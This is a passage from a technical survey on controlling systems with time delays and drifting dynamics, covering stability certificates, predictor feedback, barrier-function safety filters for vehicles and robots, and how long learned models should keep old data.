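The strongest guarantee holds for *every delay*, however long. Feedback of the form −k·x cannot achieve this in the scalar example, since no gain works at a delay of five steps. It is possible for x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·x(t−d) if |a| + |b| < 1. Then

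W = |x(t)| + |b|·(|x(t−1)| + … + |x(t−d)|)

falls by at least (1 − |a| − |b|)·|x(t)| at each step. With a = 0.6 and b = −0.3 the fall is at least 0.1·|x(t)|. Since W cannot become negative, the sum of all future |x(t)| is at most 10 times the initial W, and x must tend to zero. The delay affects only the initial value of W.

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee of this kind for neural-network controllers. They require a *positive system*, in which states that start non-negative stay non-negative. In one dimension their equation is

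dx/dt = a₀·x(t) + a₁·x(t−τ) + Φ(x(t−τ)),

where Φ is the network. They bound it between two straight lines, γ₁·x ≤ Φ(x) ≤ γ₂·x for x in some range of non-negative values. If a₁ + γ₁ ≥ 0, the delayed terms can never push the state below zero. If also a₀ + a₁ + γ₂ < 0, the Krasovskii functional

W = x(t) + (a₁ + γ₂)·(integral of x from t − τ to t)

falls at a rate of at least |a₀ + a₁ + γ₂|·x(t), whatever τ is.

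The test system has three states. If they start equal, they stay equal and each follows dx/dt = −5·x(t) + 9·x(t−τ) + u. Without control, the states grow because 9 exceeds 5. The network's output lies between −9·x(t−τ) and −7.32·x(t−τ), which leaves a delayed term of at most 1.68·x(t−τ). The immediate term −5·x(t) outweighs this at any delay.

The theorem cannot be applied to the standard scalar system with a = 1.2, because its two conditions imply that the part of the dynamics without delay is stable, and in that system this part is unstable. Positivity also rules out deviations that change sign, such as a truck's gap that is sometimes too long and sometimes too short.

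Where the theorem applies, the check is very fast. Montazeri and Siami compared it with a semidefinite program, a type of matrix optimization, which builds the delay into an augmented state and covers only the given delays. In two configurations, each with a delay of seven steps, their check took about 0.00005 seconds. The semidefinite program took 2.22 seconds in one and found no certificate in the other. Montazeri and Siami leave the calculation of the region of attraction to earlier work.

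### Training a delayed model to be stable

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a Razumikhin function to stop a learned model from diverging. Their model is a neural network that predicts the rate of change of x from the present value and several past ones:

dx/dt = f(x(t), x(t−τ), …, x(t−K·τ)).

The past values can also replace missing measurements, such as a pendulum's speed when only its angle is known.

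A second network represents V. Its construction makes V zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so training has to enforce only the decrease. At each sampled history, the program checks whether q·V(x(t)) is at least as large as all the recent values of V. If so, it adds the penalty

max(0, dV/dt + α·V(x(t))).

Otherwise the penalty is zero. The program trains the dynamics model and V together on the sum of this penalty and the usual prediction error. The length of history used in the check is set separately and can exceed the model's delay, for the same reason that a window of three states helped in the scalar loop.

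They tested the method on a double pendulum with friction. They trained the model on four trajectories, using only noisy measurements of the two angles. Over 20 repetitions, the ordinary model's median prediction stayed stable on new trajectories, but its upper 95% quantile diverged. The model with the Razumikhin penalty stayed stable on all test trajectories and fitted the training data about as well as the ordinary model.

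The same penalty can train a controller when the dynamics are known. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues started from a standard linear controller, designed without accounting for the delay, that failed to stabilize an inverted pendulum with an input delay of 0.03 and a cart-pole with a delay of 0.05. Training with the penalty stabilized both. They note that beyond some critical delay the controller would also need its past inputs, as in the scalar example.

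Their theorem covers more than the training trajectories, but it requires very dense data. Suppose the penalty is zero along all trajectories from the training histories up to a time T. The model then also converges from other histories, up to time T and down to a distance ε from the target, if each of those histories lies within

δ = ε·exp(−(L + γ)·T)

of a training history. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and γ the guaranteed rate of decay. With L + γ = 2, T = 5 and ε = 0.1, δ is about 0.0000045. Covering a set of possible histories this densely is hardly feasible, so the experiments are better evidence for the penalty as a training method than for a certificate. And when the dynamics are learned, even a complete proof would cover the real system only if the model were calibrated.

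### Many agents with late messages

In *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) object to the positivity requirement because many practical systems do not satisfy it. They study networks of agents, such as vehicles in a platoon, that receive each other's states after a delay. They seek a bound on every agent's deviation that holds for all delays up to a known limit and does not grow with the number of agents.

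Each agent i has its own Razumikhin function V_i. The theorem concerns the moments when no recent value of V, for the agent itself or its neighbours, exceeds p·V_i(x_i(t)), where p > 1. At those moments it requires

V_i(x_i(t+1)) ≤ Σ γ_ij·V_j(x_j(t)) + ψ·|w_i(t)|,

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours and w_i is the disturbance. For each agent, the weights γ_ij must add up to at most 1 − ε, so that the influence of all the agents together shrinks.

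As stated, this condition is not sufficient. When some recent value exceeds p·V_i(x_i(t)), nothing limits V_i at the next step. Consider two agents, each with V(x) = |x| and the dynamics

x_i(t+1) = 10·max(0, |x_j(t−1)| − p·|x_i(t)|),

where j is the other agent. Whenever the theorem's precondition holds, the next state is zero, so the required inequality holds too. But if both agents start with x(−1) = 1 and x(0) = 0, their states go 1, 0, 10, 0, 100 and so on. The proof bounds V in each of the two cases separately and overlooks this jump between them. A stronger condition would close the gap by limiting V_i(x_i(t+1)) to (1 − ε) times the largest recent value, plus the disturbance term.

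The training loss has three parts. The first keeps the controller close to an existing controller that performs well. The second keeps V_i between two multiples of the distance from the target. The third is zero if the precondition fails or the required inequality holds, in each case with a small margin. The program also rescales the weights γ_ij so that their sums stay within the limit.

Verification has two stages. Outside the level set where every V_i is at most R, the program tests the conditional rule on a grid of histories reachable from the starting set. Inside the level set, it tests the inequality without the precondition. Lipschitz margins extend both tests to the points between grid points, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues. If a history fails, the program adds it to the training data and retrains. The second stage is incomplete because its grid contains only present states, while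 the next state also depends on late messages.

Agents with the same dynamics, neighbours and delays can share one certificate, so the program has to verify it for only one of these agents. This made verification about as fast for 50 vehicles as for 10. Without sharing, verification took about 12 times as long for 10 vehicles and exceeded the five-hour limit for 50.

Zhou and colleagues tested the controllers on simulated vehicle platoons, drone formations and microgrids (small local power networks). The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error for the larger of two disturbances in each case.

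| Controller | Platoon | Drones | Microgrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 2.23 | 34.712 | 0.137 |
| Original controller with a predictor | 2.12 | 34.317 | 0.138 |
| Earlier certificate method (Compositional ISS) | 1.81 | 34.704 | 0.142 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.78 | 34.698 | 0.133 |

The new method did best on the platoon and the microgrid. On the drones, all the errors were within about 1% of each other, and the predictor had the lowest. For the smaller disturbances, the new method reduced the original controller's error by 23% on the platoon, 12% on the microgrid and 0.05% on the drones.

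These tracking results are good, but the stability claim is weaker, even apart from the gaps in the theorem and the second stage. Zhou and colleagues set the disturbance to zero during verification and checked reachable histories for 50 steps. They assumed that V shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step, but with their p = 1.01 the theorem's formula gives at best 0.995. Starting from V = 1, reaching their R = 0.15 would take 38 steps at the assumed rate, but at least 384 at the theorem's rate.

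The method also assumes that each agent measures its own state and acts on it without delay. Only the messages between agents are late, which is much easier to handle than a delay in sensing or acting. Suppose two agents with x_i(t+1) = 1.2·x_i(t) + u_i(t) use the policy u_i(t) = −0.9·x_i(t) + 0.5·x_j(t−s). Each new deviation is then at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 times the largest recent one, however late the messages are. If the messages instead arrive at once but the actions take effect one step late, agents that start with opposite deviations each follow x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 1.4·x(t−1), and both diverge. A platoon of trucks with slow brakes has this delay in acting, even if its radio links have no delay.

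## Predicting past the delay and filtering unsafe actions

A stability certificate tests an existing controller. *Predictor feedback* is a way to design a controller for a system with an actuation delay. The controller uses its model to predict the state the system will be in when the new action takes effect, then chooses the action as if that were the current state. A *safety filter* can check the action at the same predicted state before the controller sends it.

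### Running the model over the delay

In the scalar example, the action u(t) first acts on the state x(t+d). Without noise, the system equation gives

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t−d)

x(t+2) = a²·x(t) + a·u(t−d) + u(t−d+1)

and so on. After d steps the result is the predicted state

p(t) = aᵈ·x(t) + aᵈ⁻¹·u(t−d) + … + a·u(t−2) + u(t−1).

The controller can calculate p(t) at time t, because it needs only the present state and the d stored actions. One step later, the oldest action has taken effect and u(t) has joined the queue. Substituting both changes gives

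p(t+1) = a·p(t) + u(t) + aᵈ·w(t).

This equation no longer contains the delay, so any gain k between 0.2 and 2.2, the range that works without delay, also stabilizes the delayed system if the policy is −k·p instead of −k·x. Suppose d = 4, the queue is empty, there is no noise and the policy is −1.2·p. From x = 1, the controller predicts 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 and sends −2.49. The state rises through 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 to 2.07, and then the action arrives and brings it to zero.

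The method has four premises:

- The controller knows the delay. The unstable run with u = −1.2·x and d = 1 shows what can happen when it assumes no delay at all.
- The model is accurate. If the controller believes that a is 1.15 when it is 1.2, its prediction from an empty queue is 4% too low after one step and 16% too low after four. Drift can make an accurate model wrong in the same way.
- The controller has stored the actions it actually sent. If the actuator cuts off large actions, the queue must contain the reduced values.
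- The state is still safe when the first new action arrives, because earlier actions determine everything until then.

Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, handle the last two premises by assuming that the system receives zero input until the first action arrives, so the queue starts with zeros. They predict over one known delay because requiring safety for a whole set of possible delays would make the controller perform worse.

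### What a perfect model cannot recover

The prediction leaves out noise that arrives during the delay. When u(t) takes effect, the next state is

x(t+d+1) = a·p(t) + u(t) + aᵈ·w(t) + … + a·w(t+d−1) + w(t+d).

The controller can compute the first two terms when it chooses u(t), but none of the d + 1 noise terms. In the worst case, the noise terms produce an error of W·(1 + a + … + aᵈ), which no policy can avoid under delay. The policy u = −a·p achieves this bound because it makes the first two terms cancel.

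*WheelCon* (2018), which presents a steering game for studying human reflexes, uses a system with a = 1 and gives the smallest possible worst-case error as the delay T times the size of the disturbance. Its controller already has access to the present disturbance, so T corresponds to d + 1 here. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) likewise separates out a part of the worst-case error that depends only on the total delay. For a = 1, the error grows by W with each step of delay and reaches 21·W at d = 20, compared with about 225·W for a = 1.2.

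Delay also reduces the set of states from which the controller can recover. If actions must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no noise, the controller can recover exactly when |p| < 5. With an empty queue, p is 1.2ᵈ·x, so the starting state must satisfy |x| < 5/1.2ᵈ.

| Delay d | Unavoidable error under noise of size up to W | Recoverable distance without noise, empty queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00·W | 5.00 |
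| 1 | 2.20·W | 4.17 |
| 2 | 3.64·W | 3.47 |
| 3 | 5.37·W | 2.89 |
| 4 | 7.44·W | 2.41 |

Whether the controller can recover depends on the queue of pending actions as well as the state. With d = 4 and four pending actions of −1, it can recover from any x between about 0.18 and 5, the same upper limit as without delay. With four pending actions of +1, it cannot recover even from x = 0, because those actions take the state to 5.37, where the strongest correction cannot stop it from growing.

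When the system has both noise and limited actions, the equation for p contains noise of size up to aᵈ·W, and an action of size 1 must be larger than this noise. At d = 4, this requires W to be below 0.48, compared with 1 without delay.

If the controller knows the noise for the present step and the next one in advance, it can cancel both terms, which reduces the unavoidable error at d = 4 from 7.44·W to 3.64·W. A truck gets such a preview when the vehicle ahead announces by radio that it is about to brake. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Yang and Ozay, 2020) computes the largest safe set for linear systems with delayed actions and can include such previews. It replaces the delayed system with a delay-free one that has the same number of state variables, which scales much better with the delay than adding every pending action to the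 state. The equation for p is such a delay-free system for the scalar example. To keep |x| below a limit X, the controller keeps |p| below X − W·(1 + a + … + aᵈ⁻¹), where the subtracted term covers the noise during the delay.

### The safety filter

A safety filter takes a proposed action u_des from any controller and replaces it by the closest action that satisfies a barrier condition. At each step it solves the problem

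minimize (u − u_des)² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(present state).

When the condition is linear in u, this is a *quadratic program*, a standard optimization problem that a computer can solve quickly. If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose x must not exceed 11 in the scalar example, and let h(x) = 11 − x. With η = 0.5 and no delay, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 5.5 − 0.7·x, and the filter sends the smaller of u_des and this limit.

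*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses the same kind of one-step condition for systems in which the present action affects the next value of h. Under an actuation delay of d steps, u(t) first affects h at step t + d + 1, so the filter has to compare h at the predicted state with h one step later. In the scalar example, this changes the limit to u ≤ 5.5 − 0.7·p.

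The next table compares the two versions for d = 2 without noise, starting from x = 5 with an empty queue. The proposed action is always zero.

| Step | Filter uses the present state | Filter uses the predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.7 |

The first filter intervenes only at step 3, when x reaches 8.6, and its correction does not affect the state until step 6. The second filter predicts this value at step 1 and corrects in time. Under the second filter, the state approaches 11 and stays there rather than returning to the target, because the filter enforces only the barrier condition.

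### When past states affect the system

Prediction can remove an actuation delay, but a system's own motion may also depend on past states. Kiss and colleagues give the example of metal cutting, where a delayed effect of chip formation can cause vibrations. For such systems they replace the barrier function by a *control barrier functional* H, which depends on the recent history. The filter chooses the closest action to the desired one that satisfies

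dH/dt ≥ −α(H),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is the continuous-time form of the barrier condition.

One of their examples is the system

dx/dt = x(t)³ + x(t−τ)·u(t),

which can grow to infinity in finite time if u is zero. To keep x between −1 and 1, they use H = 1 − x(t)². With α(H) = H, the filter leaves a desired action of zero unchanged until x reaches about 0.71. After that it holds dx/dt at (1 − x²)/(2x), which falls to zero as x approaches 1. In a simulation that started from a constant history of 0.4, the state stayed within the limit. The action would have no effect if x(t−τ) were zero, so the example depends on a history that stays away from zero.

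H can also limit the average of x² over the last τ seconds, which lets x² briefly exceed 1. The present action does not immediately affect the rate of change of this average, so Kiss and colleagues use an extended functional, dH/dt + α(H), whose rate of change depends on the action. If H and the extended functional both start non-negative, keeping the extended functional non-negative also keeps H non-negative. No such construction works for a rule that contains only x(t−τ), because no present action can change a past state.

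### Moving obstacles and imperfect predictions

A vehicle in traffic has to predict the motion of other vehicles as well as its own. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) uses a barrier function H(x, e) that depends on the state x of the controlled system and the state e of its surroundings. The filter applies the barrier condition to predictions of both. The controller can calculate the future x from its stored actions, but it has to estimate the future e.

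In one simulation, a car with a 1 s delay had to keep its speed in metres per second below twice its gap in metres to the vehicle ahead. A filter that ignored the delay failed even when the vehicle ahead drove at constant speed. A predictor that assumed constant speed for the vehicle ahead worked until that vehicle braked at 2 m/s².

Molnar and colleagues then assumed only that the other vehicle's acceleration never exceeded 2.5 m/s² in either direction. Over a delay τ, the predicted speed can be wrong by up to 2.5·τ and the predicted position by up to 1.25·τ². The filter allowed for both errors, which kept the car safe but made it more cautious. When both vehicles travel at the same constant speed, the filter lets the car hold its speed only if the gap is at least 2.1 m longer than the safety rule requires. With a delay of 0.5 s, the extra gap would be 0.7 m.

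Another simulation used a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, that had to avoid an obstacle moving towards it at 0.5 m/s. With a delay of 0.1 s, the filter that ignored delay failed, and its commands became much larger. The predictive filter avoided the obstacle even though it underestimated the obstacle's speed by 10%, but the simulation assumed that the controller predicted the Segway's own motion exactly. The Segway had leaned back to pass under the obstacle when there was no delay, whereas with the delay it first reversed to make room and then leaned forward.

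In their later study of a heavy truck, Molnar and colleagues also allowed for errors in the vehicle model. They treated a wrong prediction as a disturbance, equal to the difference between the action the controller sends and the one it would send with a perfect prediction. The safety rule required a gap of at least 3 m plus twice the speed. The controller subtracted 2·exp(−0.3·h) m/s² from the commanded acceleration, where h is the distance in metres beyond the required gap. At h = 0, this is enough to offset a disturbance of 2 m/s². At h = 10, the controller subtracts only 0.1 m/s². Larger disturbances can push the truck out of the safe set, but only by a bounded amount.

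In a simulated emergency stop by the vehicle ahead, the truck had a delay of 0.5 s and an additional lag of 0.25 s that the model left out. A controller that used this correction but treated the delay as another disturbance violated the safety rule slightly and needed large commands. The predictive controller kept the truck safe with much smaller commands, although it assumed no disturbance and constant acceleration of the vehicle ahead. An approximate prediction can therefore be much better than none, at least in this scenario.

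### Meeting limits on the state and the action together

Late corrections tend to be large, so they are more likely to exceed what the brakes can do. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, include the limit on the action in the filter. Their controller sets the rate at which the action changes:

du/dt = φ(x_p, u) + v.

Here x_p is the predicted state, φ moves u towards the desired action, and v is the filter's correction. Because u now changes continuously, a barrier function can depend on it in the same way as on the state. For a car that must not accelerate or brake harder than u_max, the action barrier is h_u = u_max² − u². The barrier for the gap is

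h_x = D − 1.8·v_car − (v_L − v_car)²/(2·u_max) − 3,

where D is the gap, v_car the car's speed and v_L the speed of the vehicle ahead. The squared term is the distance the car needs to match that speed when braking at u_max. Since v does not affect the rate of change of h_x directly, the filter uses the extended barrier h_e = dh_x/dt + α(h_x), as in the example with the moving average.

Each barrier gives a linear condition on v,

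b·v ≥ s + r,

where b is the derivative of the barrier with respect to u, s collects the remaining terms and r is a safety margin for prediction errors. Suppose the controller uses an estimate x̂_p instead of the true future state x_p, and q is the filter's rule for choosing v. The rate du/dt is then wrong by

φ(x̂_p, u) + q(x̂_p, u) − φ(x_p, u) − q(x_p, u).

If L_φ and L_q are the Lipschitz constants of φ and q, this error is at most δ = (L_φ + L_q) times the largest prediction error. The margin is

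r = μ₀·exp(−λh)·|b| + σ₀·exp(−λh)·b²,

with positive constants μ₀, σ₀ and λ. At the boundary, the error can lower dh/dt by at most δ·|b|, while the margin raises it by at least μ₀·|b|. The system therefore stays in the safe set if δ ≤ μ₀. If δ is larger, the theorem guarantees only that it stays in a larger set, which grows with the error. The engineer has to calculate δ for the filter with its margin included, because changing the margin can also change L_q.

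The two conditions may conflict even if each has a solution on its own. During braking, b_e for the gap can be negative while b_u for the action is positive. The gap condition then sets a maximum for v and the action condition sets a minimum. A suitable v exists exactly when the minimum is no greater than the maximum, which means

(s_e + r_e)·|b_u| + (s_u + r_u)·|b_e| ≤ 0.

The margins r_e and r_u, which protect against prediction errors, make the inequality harder to satisfy and can make two otherwise compatible conditions incompatible. Kiss and colleagues advise verifying the inequality or designing φ to enforce it.

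They argue that the squared term in h_x reduces the range of speeds at which the conditions can conflict. However, their formula for b_e has a sign error. Differentiating h_x gives

b_e = −1.8 − (v_car − v_L)/u_max,

which is negative whenever the car is faster than the vehicle ahead. In the cruise-control example, the inequality therefore needs checking for as long as the car is braking to match the other vehicle's speed. The squared term is still useful because it reserves enough distance for limited braking.

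In their simulation, a car started 105 m behind a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s. The car's initial speed was 20 m/s, its desired speed was 24 m/s, its action limit was 1.96 m/s² and its delay was 1.2 s. The car violated both limits without prediction but met them with an exact prediction, which also gave it the same speed and gap margin as the delay-free system.

In a second test, the controller assumed a delay of only 0.6 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the delay error alone amounts to 6 m of gap. The car violated the gap rule without the margin r and satisfied both limits with it. Kiss and colleagues do not report δ for this run, so the result shows that the margin worked here but does not show that the theorem's condition held. They leave tests on physical hardware to future work.

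### A learned policy behind the filter

The filter does not depend on where the desired action comes from, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning can supply it. At each step, the controller

1. uses the model and the stored actions to predict the state on which the new action will act,
2. asks the policy for an action in that state,
3. replaces it, if necessary, by the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition,
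4. sends the result and adds it to the queue.

The controller must store the corrected action, both for later predictions and for training the model. In the filter example, the policy proposed zero at step 1, but the filter sent −0.55. Two steps later, that action took effect and the state went from 8.64 to 9.82. A learner that had recorded the proposed zero would estimate a as 9.82/8.64 ≈ 1.14 instead of 1.2.

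In discrete time, the safety proof requires only that every action sent satisfy the barrier condition, so the policy can be untrained or explore at random. The continuous-time theorems also require the final controller to be locally Lipschitz, a condition that random exploration does not meet. Molnar et al. and Kiss et al. used only hand-designed controllers to supply the desired action, so their simulations do not show how well a policy learns behind such a filter.

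If the model is learned too, the filter has to allow for the model's error over the whole delay. In the earlier example, actions were between −1 and 1, and a was known only to lie between 1.1 and 1.3. This uncertainty reduced the certified distance without delay from 5 to 3.33. With d = 4 and an empty queue, it reduces the distance by more than half, from 2.41 to 3.33/1.3⁴ ≈ 1.17. Molnar and colleagues note that machine learning can provide the prediction, but their guarantee then requires a bound on the prediction error.

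### When no safe action exists

A filter can only choose among actions that the system can carry out. Suppose actions in the earlier example with h = 11 − x are limited to between −1 and 1. At a predicted state of 9.5, the barrier condition requires an action of −1.15 or less, so the quadratic program has no solution. Applying −1 at each step moves the state to 10.4 and then to 11.5, beyond the limit of 11. The controller could no longer recover once the predicted state had passed 5.

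The engineer therefore has to build the barrier function from the states where recovery is possible, which may be far fewer than the permitted states. In this example, h = 5 − x works because the condition never requires an action below −1 for predicted states up to 5. A second barrier, 5 + x, does the same for negative states. Such functions are difficult to find in larger systems. Molnar and colleagues point to the *backup set method*, which simulates the system forwards to handle limits on the actions.

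A suitable barrier function cannot guarantee safety if the pending actions take the system out of the permitted set, or if the surroundings violate the filter's assumptions. The cruise-control filter assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s², so its guarantee does not cover a harder stop. The engineer has to decide in advance what the controller should do when the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking, for example, may make a collision less severe, but the barrier proof no longer applies.

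## Keeping a learned model calibrated while the system drifts

A grid test, a predictor or a safety filter can work with a learned model if the model's error bounds contain the true dynamics. The standard proof that they do assumes the system does not change. If the system drifts, its dynamics can move outside the bounds while new data keep narrowing the bounds.

### Why old data mislead

With a fixed kernel, a Gaussian process's variance σ² depends on the states and actions at which the controller took measurements, but not on the measured values. Each new measurement therefore lowers σ or leaves it unchanged, even if it contradicts all the earlier ones. The best guess μ mixes old and new measured values, so it is biased towards the old dynamics, and σ does not include this bias. Iten and colleagues call this the stale data problem.

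In the scalar example, suppose that a has risen by 0.0005 per step for 400 steps, from 1.0 to 1.2. Each step gives a reading of a with a standard deviation of 0.5, which corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the next state when x is 0.2 from the target. The average of all 400 readings is about 1.1, with a statistical error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. A certificate based on these numbers would use 1.125 as the upper bound on a. With actions limited to ±1, it would cover every state less than 1/0.125 = 8 from the target, but the controller can recover only from states less than 5 away.

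### How much data to keep

If the controller averages only the last W readings, the average lags behind the present value of a by about r·W/2, where r is the drift per step. The total error is then about

r·W/2 + 0.5/√W.

| Readings kept, W | Error from drift | Statistical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
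| 1,600 | 0.400 | 0.013 | 0.413 |

For r = 0.0005, the total error is smallest at W = 100, where it is 0.075. A longer window makes the model worse, even though the statistical error, the only part that a fixed-system model includes, keeps falling. With 100 readings, the average is typically 1.175. Adding 0.075 gives an upper limit of 1.25 for a and a certified distance of 4, which is below the true limit of 5. This calculation uses one standard deviation for the statistical error. A cautious engineer would use two, which increases the best window to about 159 readings and the total error to 0.119.

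The total error is smallest with a window of (0.5/r)^(2/3) readings, where r is the drift rate, and this minimum error grows with the cube root of r. If the drift is eight times as fast, the minimum error doubles and the best window is a quarter as long. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the same cube-root law for learning to classify drifting data and cite a proof that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

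### An error bound with a drift term

To extend this trade-off to whole functions, Iten and colleagues limit the drift with a *variation budget* P_N for N episodes:

‖f₂ − f₁‖ + ‖f₃ − f₂‖ + … + ‖f_N − f_(N−1)‖ ≤ P_N.

Here f_n is the system's dynamics in episode n, and the norm is the one the kernel defines. In the scalar example with a linear kernel, it is the size of the change in a. A system that alternates between 1.2 and 1.4 adds 0.2 to its total at every switch, so the total keeps growing even though only two sets of dynamics occur.

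Suppose the controller fits its model to episodes m to n − 1. Iten and colleagues adapt a result that Zhou and Shroff (2021), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, proved for maximizing a changing function. With probability at least 1 − δ, each component of the dynamics satisfies

|f_n(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) + ξ·(total drift from episode m to episode n)

for all episodes n and all state–action pairs z. The first term is the usual statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the error from drift, with the coefficient

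ξ = 2·k_max·√((n − m)·(1 + s²)·γ) / s²,

where k_max is an upper bound on the kernel, s² is the noise variance and γ is the information capacity of the retained data. Keeping more episodes increases both the drift they contain and the factor ξ by which the bound multiplies it.

This bound is very loose. With k_max = 1, s = 0.1, γ = 10 and ten retained episodes, ξ is about 2,010. A total drift of only 0.001 would then add 2 to the error bound, twice the model's maximum prior standard deviation. The formula shows how the error depends on the amount of data, but a grid test with a margin this large would certify almost nothing.

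### Resets, sliding windows and regret

Iten and colleagues compare a controller that empties its data buffer every H episodes with one that keeps only the last w episodes. Both plan with the uncertainty bonus described earlier. The drift term adds the same amount to the bound on every policy's return, so the planner can leave it out without changing which policy ranks highest. A safety test has to include it, because even a uniform error can still push an apparently safe policy over the limit.

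They measure performance by *dynamic regret*, the return lost over all N episodes relative to the best policy for each episode's dynamics. With p standing for H or w, and γ for the information capacity of p episodes, the regret is at most of the order

N·√(γ³/p) + γ·p^(3/2)·P_N,

apart from logarithmic factors. A larger p reduces the first term, the cost of learning from little data, and increases the second, the cost of stale data. If p grows like √N, both terms grow like N^(3/4), apart from γ and P_N. The average regret per episode then tends to zero if the drift slows down enough, for example if P_N grows only like log N.

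A machine that wears at a constant rate does not meet that condition because its P_N grows in proportion to N, so no choice of p makes this bound grow more slowly than N. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) point out in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that under constant gradual change even the best achievable regret grows linearly. The controller can track the wear, but always with some error, like the 0.075 in the scalar example.

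Resets and sliding windows have the same regret bound up to a logarithmic factor, but regret sums performance over many episodes, which hides how the two methods differ from step to step. Four steps after a reset, the statistical error in the scalar example is 0.25, so a controller that relied on this estimate could certify a distance of only about 2.2. A sliding window avoids these periodic losses of data.

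Low regret also does not imply safety. For N = 10,000, N^(3/4) is 1,000, so a regret of that order could include a thousand crashes that each reduce the return by one unit. Iten and colleagues impose no safety constraint, and their method does not certify a region of attraction.

### How the method performed

Iten and colleagues first tested the Gaussian-process version on a simulated pendulum, halving the maximum torque from episode 10 onward. Across five random seeds, the regret of SOMBRL, the same kind of planner without forgetting, grew linearly. Both versions with forgetting adapted and recovered their performance.

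In the next experiments, the model was an ensemble of five neural networks, and the actuators weakened to between 20% and 30% of their original strength in eight simulated tasks, from the pendulum to a humanoid. All methods performed about equally well before the change, but both forgetting versions accumulated much less regret than SOMBRL afterwards. These versions also moved the weights of the model and the policy 20% of the way towards random new values at set intervals. Moving the policy's weights much further made performance clearly worse.

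These results are good evidence that a well-chosen window helps. However, Iten and colleagues tuned the window for each task, from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker. The decay also levelled off, so the total drift stayed finite, the case that best suits their theory.

In an experiment with six seeds, the radio-controlled car had to park at a target, first by sliding into place and later, with less power, by parking normally. The maximum throttle fell to 25% within three episodes after episode 14. After 30 episodes, the version with resets parked successfully and SOMBRL did not. The resets came every 15 episodes, so the controller emptied its buffer just as the throttle began to fall. If the throttle had changed halfway between two resets, old runs would have stayed in the buffer for another seven or eight episodes.

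### Letting uncertainty grow again

A controller can also discount old data gradually, for example by multiplying the weight of every old reading by a factor λ below 1 at each step. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) uses this method to estimate the scatter of a vehicle's prediction errors, and describes it as acting like a window of about 1/(1 − λ) steps. In the scalar example, λ = 0.98 gives the same total error of 0.075 as a window of 100 readings, because the average age of the data is about 50 steps in both cases. The vehicle controller's safety argument requires the estimated scatter to be at least as large as the true scatter, but there is no proof that this holds when conditions change.

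*Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2016) builds forgetting into the Gaussian process itself. It assumes that the unknown function changes at each step according to

f_t = √(1 − ε)·f_(t−1) + √ε·g_t,

where g_t is a new random function and ε is the rate of change. The kernel between two measurements then shrinks with the time between them. Suppose one measurement has reduced the standard deviation at its location from 1 to 0.10. With ε = 0.01 and no further data, the standard deviation rises again to 0.32 after 10 steps and 0.80 after 100. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a closely related method as "back-to-prior" forgetting, because the model gradually returns to what it assumed before seeing any data.

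*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) shows that this forgetting allows a constant β, since the model can no longer become permanently overconfident at any one point. Its regret analysis does not require the error bounds to hold at all times simultaneously, but the safety proof for learned models needs bounds that hold after every update. The method also requires a known ε. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (February 2025) found no direct use of such time-dependent models in predictive control and called formal guarantees for them a challenging open task.

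### Four responses to slow wear

Forgetting is one of four common responses to drift:

- *Forgetting* removes or discounts old data continually.
- *Change detection* keeps all the data until a test indicates that the system has changed, and then resets the data or the model.
- *Context inference* uses recent behaviour to work out which of several known conditions the system is in.
- *Online parameter adaptation* keeps the form of the model fixed and continually re-estimates a few numbers in it.

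For slow wear, parameter adaptation is a natural choice if the engineer knows which parameters change, because estimating a few parameters takes much less fresh data than relearning a whole function. Forgetting old data doesn't require this knowledge, but it does require a suitable data window. Context inference suits wear poorly if it assumes a small set of fixed conditions, since wear varies continuously. Tomashevskiy's survey also describes a model by Xie and colleagues that learns how the hidden condition evolves, so the controller can prepare for the next episode's dynamics.

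Change detection can miss slow wear entirely. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, monitors the prediction loss of a learned model with a CUSUM test, which adds up unusually large losses. At each check, the program updates a score S to

max(0, S + z − 0.5),

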